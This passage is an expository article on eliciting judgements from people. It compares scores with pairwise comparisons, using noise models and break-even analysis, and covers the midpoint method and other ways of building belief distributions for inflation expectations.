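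If scoring is slow mainly because judges struggle to choose between neighbouring numbers, a coarser scale could also speed it up. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) point out that examiners find it difficult and time-consuming to choose an exact mark within a broad level of performance. In the method they developed, examiners choose only the level, and several people can mark each essay in the time saved. They cite earlier research which found that dropping the marks within levels loses little information.

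Comparisons also need quality control. Walland and Benton had 15 examiners compare and rank essays, and discarded one examiner's judgements because they fitted the statistical model so badly. *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* raises concerns that these methods may demand more mental effort from examiners and work less well with novices.

### What a comparison leaves out

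A comparison does not show whether either item is any good. A worker who prefers one tagline to another may think both are excellent or both are useless. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because improving every tagline by the same amount would leave all the choices unchanged. An exam board that has to decide who passes therefore needs other information, such as known marks for a few of the essays that examiners compare. The title *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes a similar combination, in which comparisons provide the order and scores fix the scale.

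A single comparison also doesn't show how large the difference is. The asker can estimate the difference by repeating the comparison many times and counting how often each item wins, since people make more mistakes when two items are close. This works only if people sometimes disagree. If everyone can see that a circle filling 60% of its box is bigger than one filling 10%, everyone will also see that a circle filling 90% is bigger than the one filling 10%, so these comparisons can't distinguish the two larger circles. The asker would have to have people compare those two directly or link them through comparisons with other circles of similar size.

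Students may also want to know why their essay received its mark. An examiner who uses a mark scheme can point to the vocabulary or the spelling. Walland and Benton told examiners who compared essays that they didn't need to justify their choices, and note that lack of transparency is a common concern about comparing essays this way.

The same limits apply when a judge compares two probabilities, but the advantages may not. In the experiments described here, people compared circles, ages, words and essays. None of them judged which of two answers was more likely to be right, so these results don't establish whether people find it easier to compare probabilities than to state them.

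## How much less noisy must a comparison be to be worth more than a score?

To find out which of two people is older, we can ask judges to estimate both ages or just to choose the older person. The choice is less detailed, so it is worth more only if judges make it accurately enough to compensate. Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off by using a simple model of each format to calculate how much error remains after many answers.

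### A model of each format

In the score model, each item has a true quality, and a judge's score is that quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. The score noise is the standard deviation of this error. For example, if judges estimate people's ages from photographs with a score noise of five years, about two-thirds of them will estimate that a 40-year-old is between 35 and 45.

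The comparison model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. The judge perceives the difference between two qualities, again with a random error, but reports only whether the result is above or below zero. The standard deviation of this error is the comparison noise, and it determines how often judges are right:

chance of choosing the better item = Φ(gap between the items / comparison noise)

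Here Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below x. If the comparison noise is five years, judges correctly pick a 44-year-old as older than a 40-year-old with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%.

Comparison noise applies to the difference between two items, so equal figures for comparison noise and score noise don't mean that judges are equally precise at both tasks. A judge who compares two photographs by estimating the age in each, with an independent error of five years per estimate, has a comparison noise of 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 years. If the comparison noise is lower than that, the judge gains something by seeing the photographs together.

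The score model treats every error as independent, but a judge who overestimates all ages makes the same mistake each time. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that rating scales can vary substantially between people, even after careful training, and within one person from day to day. Adjusting for each judge's habits, as Benton and Gallacher did with exam marks, can remove some of this variation, so the model may understate how informative scores can be.

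The usual version of the comparison model, Thurstone's Case V, assumes that every pair is equally noisy. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking ten people to judge the quality of distorted images. They expected more noise when the two images showed different scenes, but found no significant difference. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

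### What the theorem settles

Suppose the asker collects a large number of answers, n, about d items. Scores are spread evenly over the items, and comparisons evenly over all possible pairs. Shah and colleagues measured the average squared error per item when the asker uses the best method of estimation and the true qualities are the least favourable ones. For scores, this error is:

(score noise)² × d / n

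For comparisons, they proved that it lies between these two values:

0.0008 × κ × (comparison noise)² × d / n

(5 / κ²) × (comparison noise)² × d / n

The quantity κ depends on how widely the items' qualities may vary. For two items as far apart in quality as the asker considers possible, κ is the chance that a judge chooses the better one multiplied by the chance that the judge chooses the worse one. It is close to 1/4 if all items are nearly equal, and close to zero if the best item almost always beats the worst.

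Both errors are proportional to d / n, so the better format depends on the two noise levels and the spread of qualities. Comparisons don't fall further behind as items are added, even though the number of pairs grows faster than the number of items (100 items form 4,950 pairs). Once n is large, having money for more answers is not in itself a reason to switch formats.

But the theorem doesn't provide a practical threshold. The upper limit for comparisons is 6,250 / κ³ times the lower one, which is at least 400,000 because κ is never above 1/4. If the best and worst items are three noise units apart, the factor is about 2.5 trillion. Even in the most favourable case, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if their noise is less than 0.11 times the score noise, and scores are guaranteed to be better only if comparison noise is more than 71 times the score noise. Shah and colleagues left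 the exact boundary to future work.

### A break-even point for two items

We can get a usable threshold by applying the same models to a simpler problem. Suppose the asker wants to estimate the age difference between two people who are nearly the same age, and can collect n answers. With scores, each person receives n / 2 estimates, so the average for each has a variance of 2 × (score noise)² / n. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum:

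4 × (score noise)² / n

With comparisons, the asker estimates the difference from the share of judges who say the first person is older. Since the two are nearly the same age, each answer is like a coin toss, and the share has a variance of 1 / (4n). A small increase in the age difference raises the expected share by 0.399 times that increase divided by the comparison noise, where 0.399 is the height of a standard bell curve at its centre. Dividing the variance of the share by the square of this slope gives the variance of the estimated age difference:

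(1 / 4n) / (0.399 / comparison noise)² = 1.57 × (comparison noise)² / n

If judges could report the age difference they perceived as a number, with the same noise, the factor would be 1 instead of 1.57. Reporting only which person seems older therefore loses about 36% of the information.

Comparisons give a more accurate estimate than scores if comparison noise is less than about 1.6 times score noise, because 1.57 × (comparison noise)² must be less than 4 × (score noise)². If score noise is five years, comparison noise must be below about eight years. If both are five years, the standard error is 1 year with 100 scores and 0.63 years with 100 comparisons.

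This count favours comparisons because the judge must look at two photographs for each one. If the asker pays for each photograph viewed, n views produce n scores but only n / 2 comparisons. The factor for comparisons then doubles to 3.14, and the break-even point falls to 1.13 times the score noise.

The judge who silently estimates both ages has comparison noise 1.41 times the score noise, which lies between the two break-even points, so this judge's comparisons are worth more than scores per answer but less per photograph. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because each comparison uses two silent scores. For comparisons to be worth more than scores per photograph, their noise must be at least 20% lower than silent scoring would produce.

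If a comparison takes k times as long as a score, the per-answer threshold also changes, to 1.6 divided by the square root of k. Comparisons and scores took about equally long on Mechanical Turk, but *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons that cost three or eight times as much as scores. Comparison noise would have to be below 0.92 times score noise at three times the cost, and below 0.56 times at eight.

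### When the gap is large

As a gap grows, comparisons reveal less about its size, because almost every judge gives the same answer. The table repeats the calculation for wider gaps, measured in units of comparison noise. The last two columns show the highest comparison noise, as a multiple of score noise, at which comparisons are still better than scores.

| Gap | Judges who choose the better item | Variance factor for comparisons | Break-even, equal answers | Break-even, equal items viewed |
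|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 68.6 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A comparison carries about 44 times less information about the size of a gap when the gap is three noise units than when it is near zero. If comparison noise is five years, these gaps correspond to two people 15 years apart in age and two people of about the same age.

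These figures are an illustration derived from the two models. Shah and colleagues did not prove them, and they assume many answers. At a gap of three units, there is an 87% chance that even 100 comparisons will all agree. The gap that best fits unanimous answers is infinite, so the asker must add an assumption about how far apart items can be. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) does this by assuming in advance that qualities follow a bell curve.

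When the gap between two items is wide, comparisons can be nearly useless for measuring it but still excellent for showing which item is better. If comparison noise and score noise are equal and the gap is three units, one comparison gives the wrong order 0.13% of the time, while scoring each item once gives the wrong order 1.7% of the time.

The advantage of scores at wide gaps also depends on a fine scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating as a comparison between the item and a fixed threshold. Such a rating has the same weakness as a comparison, because two items far above the threshold both get a thumbs-up almost every time. If two nearly equal items are close to the threshold, one comparison is worth more than one thumbs rating as long as the comparison's noise is less than twice the rating's.

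### Which pairs to compare

The figure of 1.6 applies only to two items. Scores also contain information about the overall level of quality, which doesn't help to estimate differences. This is half of the information in the scores with two items, but only a tenth with ten. If the asker compares all pairs of ten nearly equal items equally often, the break-even point is 1.19 for equal numbers of answers and 0.84 for equal numbers of items viewed. With very many items, these figures fall to 1.13 and 0.80.

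The asker may not be able to have every pair compared, and a poor choice of pairs can waste most of the judges' work. Suppose ten people stand in a row and judges make n comparisons, split evenly among the nine pairs of neighbours. To estimate the age difference between the first and last person, the asker has to add up nine estimated differences. Each has 9/n times the variance of a single comparison, so their sum has 81/n times that variance. If the judges split the n comparisons evenly among all pairs instead, the estimate has only 9/n times the variance of a single comparison.

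Relying on one pair to connect two groups of items can do similar damage. Suppose judges compare every pair within each of two groups of five items, but only one pair across the groups. The asker's estimate of the difference between the groups then depends entirely on the answers for that pair, one of the 21 compared.

The table shows how many comparisons the asker would need to estimate the hardest difference equally well, as a multiple of the number needed when comparing all pairs. These multiples apply when the items are nearly equal and each chosen pair is compared the same number of times.

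| Pairs compared | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 1 |
| One central item with each of the others | 2 | 2 |
| All pairs within two halves, plus one link | 4.2 | 27 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 9 | 99 |

Shah and colleagues proved a more general version of this pattern. Comparing all pairs, or one central item with all the others, keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible as the number of items grows. The error grows faster if the comparisons form a chain, or if only a single link connects two halves of the items.

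They also recommend a type of sparse set called an expander, in which each item is in only a few pairs but no large group of items is connected to the rest by just a handful of pairs. If each of 100 items is in four pairs, judges have only 200 different pairs to compare instead of 4,950, which is much more practical for a small budget. The error still grows at the best possible rate. Asking judges to pick the best of several items instead of two can reduce the error by at most a constant factor, as long as the number of items shown stays small.

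To test the theory on real judges, Shah and colleagues recruited 140 workers on Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks: areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five sets of pairs, then repeatedly estimated the qualities from five workers' answers. Error was generally lowest for the set of all pairs and highest for the chain. This pattern agrees with the theory, though each set had only about 28 workers per task.

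Even a large number of comparisons can't put all the items on one scale if nothing links some groups of items to the others. Judges made over 500,000 comparisons for TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted images, but they compared each image only with other versions of the same scene. Their answers could not show whether a blurred lighthouse was better or worse than a noisy portrait. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues needed 15,000 more comparisons, across scenes and with the undistorted originals, to put all the images on one scale. Scores can also supply missing links. In the Mechanical Turk age task, the comparisons alone did not connect all ten people, but adding the scores let Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate everyone's age.

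The asker also needs to avoid pairs with an obvious answer, which requires some idea of the items' quality in advance. Mikhailiuk and colleagues paired images of similar quality and updated their estimates after each batch of comparisons before choosing the next. Goldberger and Rudi point out that an asker who wants the best few items but starts with random pairs may learn little of use, such as which of the two worst items is better.

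Ratings that take little effort can provide the first rough estimates. Fageot and colleagues simulated an asker who rates 100 items and then mostly compares those that seem best. They measured accuracy by a correlation that gives the best items much more weight. In one simulation, a comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings, and the correlation was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. But the budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and a few of the simulated items were far better than the rest. The gains were smaller with lower budgets.

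### Estimates from five workers

Shah and colleagues also tested whether scores or comparisons give better estimates in practice, using their Mechanical Turk tasks on misspelled words, distances and piano notes. For each task, they randomly drew five workers who had given scores and five who had made comparisons, and estimated the true values from each group. They repeated this 100 times, then rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1.

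In the table, a lower squared error is better. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation, is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
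| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons had lower squared error than scores for distances and piano notes, while scores were slightly better for misspelled words. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks, as we would expect, since they can rank items well without measuring the gaps between them. Each worker gave half as many answers when comparing as when scoring.

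Most of the differences in squared error are too small to trust. The 100 repetitions reused the same workers, about 50 per format, so they amount to roughly ten independent groups of five. With so few groups, the standard error is about 0.13 for the piano-note difference of 0.064, and about 0.08 for the misspelled-word difference of 0.008. Neither format measured the notes well. If the true values were evenly spaced, placing all ten notes in the middle of the scale would have given an error of 0.41, lower than that of either format.

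Only the difference for distances is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the published scoring results for that task contradict each other. Shah and colleagues say that comparisons do better where their advantage in raw error is larger. That claim fits the 2014 error rates but not the revised ones, where the advantage for distances is almost as small as for misspelled words.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reanalysed the Mechanical Turk data and found that comparisons had lower error than scores only for piano notes. Scores did better in the other tasks where they could test both formats. The two formats ranked the items about equally well, but comparisons took less time. The reanalysis makes comparisons' large advantage for distances in the original analysis look even less secure.

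Their own experiments give a better comparison of the noise levels. They estimated that ratings were 1.24 times as noisy as comparisons for images and 1.5 times as noisy for compressed video. These ratios use the noise per item, but a comparison involves two items, so its total noise is √2 times as large. That is about 1.14 times the rating noise for images and 0.94 times for video.

The break-even point for many nearly equal items is 1.13, so comparisons and ratings of images are worth about the same per answer, while comparisons of video are worth more. But people took an average of 3.4 seconds to compare two images and 7.7 seconds to rate one. Allowing for time raises the break-even point for images to about 1.7, so comparisons are the better choice. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached the same conclusion in simulations that used their measured times and noise levels. However, their model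 assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way and treats any differences as noise. Adjusting for those differences could reduce the advantage of comparisons.

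## Can a full distribution be built from simpler answers?

A judge who can't say whether inflation has a 25% or a 30% chance of exceeding 3% may still know whether it is more likely to end up above 3% or below. The asker can use a series of such choices to find the median of her belief and then its quartiles, and build a distribution from them. Two other ways to avoid asking for probabilities are to ask for three values and assume a shape for the distribution, or to ask for several best guesses under different penalties for guessing too high or too low.

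### Halving a range

Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls two events exchangeable if a person doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. That person must think the events are equally likely. If the two events also cover every possibility, each should have a probability of one half. This last step assumes that the person's probabilities add up to one, and Baillon's experiment suggested that they might not.

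In *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025) turned this idea into a survey question they call the midpoint method. The respondent first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates she thinks possible. The software splits that range in the middle, and she picks the part she thinks is more likely to contain next year's rate. The software then moves the dividing point into the part she picked, and she picks again, until a move is smaller than 1.5 percentage points.

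In their example, a respondent expects inflation of between 0% and 20%.

| Lower part | Higher part | More likely | Next dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 10% to 20% | higher | 15% |
| 0% to 15% | 15% to 20% | lower | 12.5% |
| 0% to 12.5% | 12.5% to 20% | lower | 11.25% |

The last move is only 1.25 points, so the software records 11.25% as her median without asking her about it. Her choices place her median between 10% and 12.5%, so the recorded figure is off by at most 1.25 points if she chose correctly.

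The software then splits the range at the median. Two choices between 0% and 11.25% put the lower quartile at 7.03%, and two more between 11.25% and 20% put the upper quartile at 12.34%. Two numbers and seven choices therefore give the asker four intervals that each hold a quarter of the probability.

To calculate a mean or a standard deviation, the asker still has to assume how the probability is spread within each quarter. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues spread it evenly, which can be a poor assumption for a wide quarter. The respondent may have given 20% as the upper limit because it is remotely possible, but think anything above 15% is almost impossible. An even spread up to 20% gives a mean of 10.2%, but if the top quarter ended at 15%, the mean would be 9.5%. *Online Appendix for A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (2025) suggests splitting any quarter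 that is still too wide.

### Two surveys of inflation expectations

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues compared the method with the ten bins of the New York Fed's survey. They questioned 811 people in the United Kingdom in September 2023, when inflation was 6.3%, and 4,018 in the United States in November 2024, when it was 2.6%. They randomly assigned each person a format. Some UK respondents used a third format, in which the ten bins were centred on the respondent's own earlier prediction instead of on zero.

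| Measure | UK, midpoint | UK, standard bins | UK, shifted bins | US, midpoint | US, standard bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected inflation | 6.2% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Average standard deviation of a respondent's distribution, in points | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Average chance of falling prices | 1.4% or 2.8% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 4% | 17.3% |
| Correlation with respondents' single predictions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
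| Average time | 109 s | 117 s | 122 s | 123 s | 140 s |
| Difficulty, from 1 (very easy) to 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The British midpoint column has two figures for falling prices because the researchers tried two versions, one of which allowed no more than two choices per percentile. Overall, respondents put the chance of falling prices at 2% to 4% with the midpoint method and 10% to 17% with bins. Although the midpoint method used many screens, it took no longer than bins and people found it no harder. The only significant difference in time was in the United States, where the midpoint method was faster.

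Shifting the bins raised expected inflation to the midpoint method's level, so the low figure from the standard bins seems to come mainly from centring the scale on zero. But the shifted bins still produced a standard deviation twice as large as the midpoint method's. Part of that gap may come from the bins overstating people's uncertainty, and part from the midpoint method understating it.

The second possibility deserves attention because the American respondents made few choices, averaging about one per percentile. At least a tenth made none because their first range was already narrow enough for the software to stop. These people's distributions came entirely from the lowest and highest rates they named, and people usually state ranges that are too narrow.

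Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also calculated each American respondent's median and chance of falling prices, then asked whether they agreed with those figures, without saying where the figures came from. For the median, 60% agreed with the midpoint figure and 58% with the bin figure. The difference was larger for the chance of falling prices, where 56% agreed with the midpoint figure and 46% with the bin figure. Most people who disagreed with the bin figure said the chance should be lower. For the midpoint figure, 26% said the chance should be higher and 18% said it should be lower.

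Some respondents can't have thought much about this check. Only 11.4% of midpoint respondents had given a negative rate as their lowest, so the calculated chance of falling prices was zero for the rest. At least 6% of midpoint respondents must therefore have said that a chance of zero was too high.

The correlations in the table also favour the midpoint method, but much of the gap comes from Americans who put some probability in the lowest bin, for deflation of 12% or more. When the researchers excluded them, the correlation for the bins rose from 0.20 to 0.6.

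A further test relied on the idea that people who expect faster price rises should be keener to buy durable goods now. The researchers gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information about professional forecasts, then estimated how the resulting changes in expectations affected views on whether it was a good time to buy. When expectations were measured with the midpoint method, higher expected inflation had a small positive effect for household goods, property and cars. When they were measured with bins, it had a significant negative effect for property and no significant effect for household goods or cars.

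### A test with known answers

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer. Each of 610 people saw 20 numbers drawn from one of two sets of 100, then described what they expected from another draw. One set was symmetric and the other had a long tail of high values. Both had a mean of about 3, and 21% of the numbers in the first set and 26% in the second were negative. The table shows how far the median participant was from the truth.

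| Measure | Symmetric, midpoint | Symmetric, bins | Lopsided, midpoint | Lopsided, bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Standard deviation | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Chance of a negative number, in points | −3 | +11 | −10 | +11 |

The midpoint method came closer on the mean and almost exactly matched the standard deviation. This is somewhat reassuring about the narrow distributions in the surveys, but people who have just seen 20 numbers know more about the range of those numbers than most people know about inflation.

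Both methods misjudged the chance of a negative number. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues attribute the midpoint method's underestimate to people's reluctance to name a negative number as the lowest possible value. Anyone who names zero or more as the minimum rules out every negative number. The researchers describe this bias as much smaller than the one from bins, which is true only for the symmetric set. For the lopsided set, the midpoint method was too low by 10 points and the bins were too high by 11. Neither method is reliable for estimating the chance of deflation in a country where it is a real possibility.

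### When one choice goes wrong

Each answer determines the next question, so a mistake affects everything after it. Suppose the respondent with the 0% to 20% range mistakenly says in the first question that inflation is more likely to be below 10%. This mistake is easy to make because the two halves of her range are close in probability. If we take the results of her correct choices as her belief, and spread the probability evenly within each quarter, she gives 43% to the lower half and 57% to the upper.

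After the slip, the software asks about 5%, then about 7.5%. She correctly chooses the higher part both times, and it records a median of 8.75%. It then searches for the quartiles on either side of the wrong median. Even if she makes no more mistakes, the result is badly distorted:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices correct | 7.0% | 11.25% | 12.3% |
| First choice wrong | 5.5% | 8.75% | 13.0% |

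The online appendix recommends a stricter stopping rule, especially for the median, so that later choices can make up for earlier errors. In this case, more questions would move the recorded median up towards 10%, but never past it, because the software doesn't return to a part of the range that she has rejected. The software would have to repeat the first question to catch the error.

Close choices cause a related problem. If the respondent thinks 12.5% divides her belief in half, she must still pick a side, and the software records either 11.25% or 13.75%. A judge with a symmetric belief faces this on the first question. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues point out that such random choices add noise but no bias to the average of a large sample. They also consider an "equally likely" button, but warn that people might press it to avoid thinking.

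The first range can affect the result even when every choice is correct. Suppose the inflation judge, whose median is about 2.6%, adds a small margin to her range and says 0% to 5%. The first dividing point is 2.5%, so she chooses the higher part. The next point is 3.75%, and the software stops and records it because the point has moved by less than 1.5 points. If she had said 1% to 5%, the first dividing point would have been 3%, she would have chosen the lower part, and the software would have recorded 2%. The same belief therefore produces recorded medians 1.75 points apart. A 1.5-point stopping rule is too coarse for such a narrow range, although it may be good enough when inflation could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

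The range may also act as an anchor, since the first question draws attention to its middle. But the judge supplies this anchor, unlike the bins on a form. In both surveys, the means of respondents' distributions tended to be closer to the lowest rate they had named than to the highest, so they were not just accepting the middle or answering at random. But neither survey randomly varied the starting range, so we can't tell from them how strongly it influences answers.

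Another difficulty is that paying for accuracy can reward dishonest answers. Suppose the inflation judge gives a range of 1% to 4% and answers three questions. The asker will pick one at random and pay her a prize if inflation falls in the part she chose. If she answers honestly, her chances of being right are 57.5%, 77.5% and 63.1%, an average of 66%. If she deliberately gives the less likely answer to the first question, her chance on that question falls to 42.5%. But the next two questions become easier, so her chances on them rise to 88.8% and 78.1%, and her average rises to 70%.

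A judge can exploit this only if she realises that her answers determine the next questions. In *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw designed a laboratory experiment around the hypothesis that people who know this will answer strategically and the rest will answer honestly. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues avoided the problem in their surveys by paying everyone a flat £2, but this gave respondents no financial reason to think carefully.

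### Three numbers and a triangle

An approach Pavlova published in 2025 needs even fewer answers. As Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues describe it, respondents give only the lowest, highest and most likely inflation rates, and the researcher approximates a distribution from those three numbers. The resulting distributions showed less expectation of deflation than those from the New York bins, and their standard deviation was 0.6 to 1 percentage points lower.

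The simplest shape that fits three such numbers is a triangle. It starts at zero at the minimum, rises in a straight line to a peak at the most likely value, and falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum. The total probability must be 1, and the area of a triangle is half its base times its height, so the height of the peak is:

2 / (maximum − minimum)

If the inflation judge says 1%, 4% and 2.5%, the triangle's base is 3 points wide and its peak is 2/3 high. The probability is then 22% between 1% and 2%, 56% between 2% and 3%, and 22% between 3% and 4%, which is fairly close to her actual belief of 15%, 55% and 30%. The triangle's mean is always the average of the three numbers, here 2.5%, while the true mean of her belief is 2.65%.

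The triangle works well here because her belief happens to look like one. Suppose she also sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that an oil crisis pushes inflation as high as 10%, and takes "highest" literally, so that the triangle stretches from 1% to 10%. Her own mean has hardly changed, but the triangle's mean jumps to 4.5%. The triangle also puts the probability of inflation above 4% at 53%, when she believes it is 0.1%.

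The triangle also largely fixes how unsure the judge appears, because its standard deviation is always between 20% and 24% of the width of the range, wherever the peak is. A judge who is almost certain of 2.5% but can imagine 1% or 4% gets the same standard deviation as one who has real doubts within that range. The lower uncertainty that Pavlova found may be closer to the truth than the figure from bins, but with a triangle it would mostly measure how wide a range people are willing to state.

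People don't seem to treat their stated limits as real limits either. In a small follow-up experiment in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, some participants gave the lowest and highest number of heads they thought possible in 100 coin tosses, then gave probabilities for intervals inside and outside that range. About 80% of them gave some probability to results outside their range, though usually no more than 10%. Both the triangle and the midpoint method set that probability to zero.

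### Guesses with unequal penalties

In that paper's main experiment, each judge made several single guesses of the same quantity under different penalties for guessing too high and too low, and didn't need to give a range. Many people adjust for such penalties in daily life. For example, someone who thinks a project will take ten days may promise it in twelve if being late is worse than being early.

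Suppose each point by which the judge guesses too low costs her 3 cents and each point by which she guesses too high costs 1 cent. As with the 9-cent and 1-cent charges for the lower end of a range, she should raise her guess until the expected saving and the expected cost balance:

3 × (chance that the truth is above the guess) = 1 × (chance that the truth is below the guess)

The two chances add up to one, so the truth must have a 3/4 chance of being below her guess, which makes the upper quartile her best guess. If the penalty for guessing too high is three times as large, her best guess is the lower quartile, and if the penalties are equal, it is the median. In general, if the penalty per point is a for guessing too low and b for guessing too high, her best guess is the value that has a probability of a / (a + b) of exceeding the truth. The inflation judge's three guesses should be about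 2.2%, 2.6% and 3.2%.

More extreme penalty ratios elicit values further out in the tails. With a ratio of 999 to 1, the best guess is a value that inflation has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding. No payment rule elicits the highest possible value exactly, but the asker can get as close to it as necessary. The judge's starting credit must cover the penalties. If her payment can't fall below zero, she loses nothing more once an error has used up her credit, so her best guesses change.

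The experiment involved 282 students in Frankfurt. Half gave three guesses and the other half gave probabilities for four preset intervals. They did this for five quantities, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the highest temperature in Frankfurt on a past day. Participants answered once, received a weak or strong hint, and answered again. The software converted their scores into a chance of winning a €10 prize.

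People who gave probabilities took an average of 96 seconds to give their first answer, and those who gave guesses were 25% faster. By the last answer, they were only 11% faster, and the difference was no longer significant. People who gave guesses also felt less insecure and more content.

Neither format gives a complete distribution, so the researchers fitted four kinds of curve to the answers. They measured accuracy with a score that compares the whole distribution with the outcome. Before the hints, the two formats were about equally accurate for four of the five quantities. For the dots, the error was about 30% larger with guesses, even with the best-fitting curve for each format. People tended to underestimate the number of dots, and the preset intervals showed them roughly how many to expect.

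The same intervals limited people's answers when they knew more. In one task, people predicted a random number from 0 to 99, and the strong hint revealed its first digit. Someone who learns the digit is 3 knows the number is in the thirties, but can only report on the form that it is between 25 and 49. With guesses, the same person can answer 32, 34 and 37. The error was almost two-thirds smaller with guesses than with intervals.

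Preset intervals led to overconfidence in eight of the 15 combinations of quantity and hint, while guesses led to it in none. This result depends on the curve, because the researchers judged each format by whichever curve suited it best. For temperatures after the strong hint, guesses also looked clearly overconfident with three of the four curves, but not with the fourth, which spreads the probability evenly between the guesses. Three quartiles contain little information about the tails, so much of the apparent caution or overconfidence comes from the researcher's choice of curve.

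One advantage of asking for guesses over repeated halving is that a mistake in one guess doesn't change the other questions. But the judge has to understand what it means for one kind of error to be penalized three times as heavily as the other. The coin-toss experiment, with 89 participants, suggests that people can do this even when the penalties are imaginary and their pay doesn't depend on their answers. It found no significant difference in accuracy between guesses and intervals.

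### Beliefs with two peaks

All three methods can miss a gap in the middle of a belief. Suppose a judge thinks a central bank will either control inflation or lose control of it. She gives a 40% chance to a rate between 0% and 2% and a 60% chance to a rate between 8% and 10%, spread evenly within each range, and rules out anything in between. Her quartiles are 1.25% and 9.17%, and her median is 8.33%.

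Even if the midpoint method or the unequal penalties reveal these three values perfectly, they show only that a quarter of the probability lies between 1.25% and 8.33%. An asker who spreads that quarter evenly will give rates between 2% and 8% a 21% chance, while a triangular distribution from 0% to 10% with its peak at 9% gives them 67%. A form with bins would have shown this difference immediately.

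More questions can reduce the error. Splitting the quarter from 1.25% to 8.33% into two equally likely parts, at 1.88%, reduces the chance wrongly given to rates between 2% and 8% from 21% to 12%. Another split would roughly halve it again. The software could make these splits automatically whenever a quarter is unusually wide, so the asker wouldn't have to suspect in advance that the belief has two peaks.

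## When should the format change from one question to the next?

A crowd worker who labels 100 photographs of animals will probably find most of them easy. Asking for several labels or a set of probabilities wastes time on a photograph that nearly everyone would label a leopard. But when people would split 55%, 30% and 15% among three labels, a single label leaves out much of the disagreement. Someone designing the task may therefore want to use more than one format.

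The asker can test several formats on a small sample and use the best one throughout, or choose a format for each photograph based on how much judges are likely to disagree about it. The asker can also leave the decision to the judges by using a flexible form, such as one that lets them mark any number of labels.

### Choosing one format after a pilot

Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot to choose between scores and comparisons. The asker collects a few answers in each format for items whose true values are known, estimates how noisy each format is, and uses comparisons for the whole task if their noise is low enough. This advice makes sense because the advantage of comparisons varied a lot between their tasks.

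A small pilot may not show which format is better, though. Suppose it consists of 50 scores and 50 comparisons, and the two items in each pair are one unit of comparison noise apart. The estimate of score noise then has a standard error of about 10%, the estimate of comparison noise about 21%, and the ratio between them about 24%. If the estimated ratio is 1.1, just under the break-even point of 1.13 for two similar items when judges view the same number of items in either format, the true ratio could easily be 0.9 or 1.3. Such a pilot can reveal a large difference between formats but not a small one. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal formats does little harm.

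The need for known answers is a bigger obstacle. Nobody knows the true quality of a tagline, and an asker who wants the distribution of a group's answers must first collect many single labels for every item in the pilot.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the idea further by looking for the format that yields the most information per second. Their task was to teach a program to tell positive words from negative ones. A judge could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed people recruited online, then used simulated judges to see how many questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the product of the two results.

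| Question | Possible answers | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and divide them | 120 | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, which was slightly less time than picking one word saved. The researchers calculated that ranking ten words at a time, which takes about 44 seconds, would give the most information per second, and they report a time saving of more than 57% over single labels.

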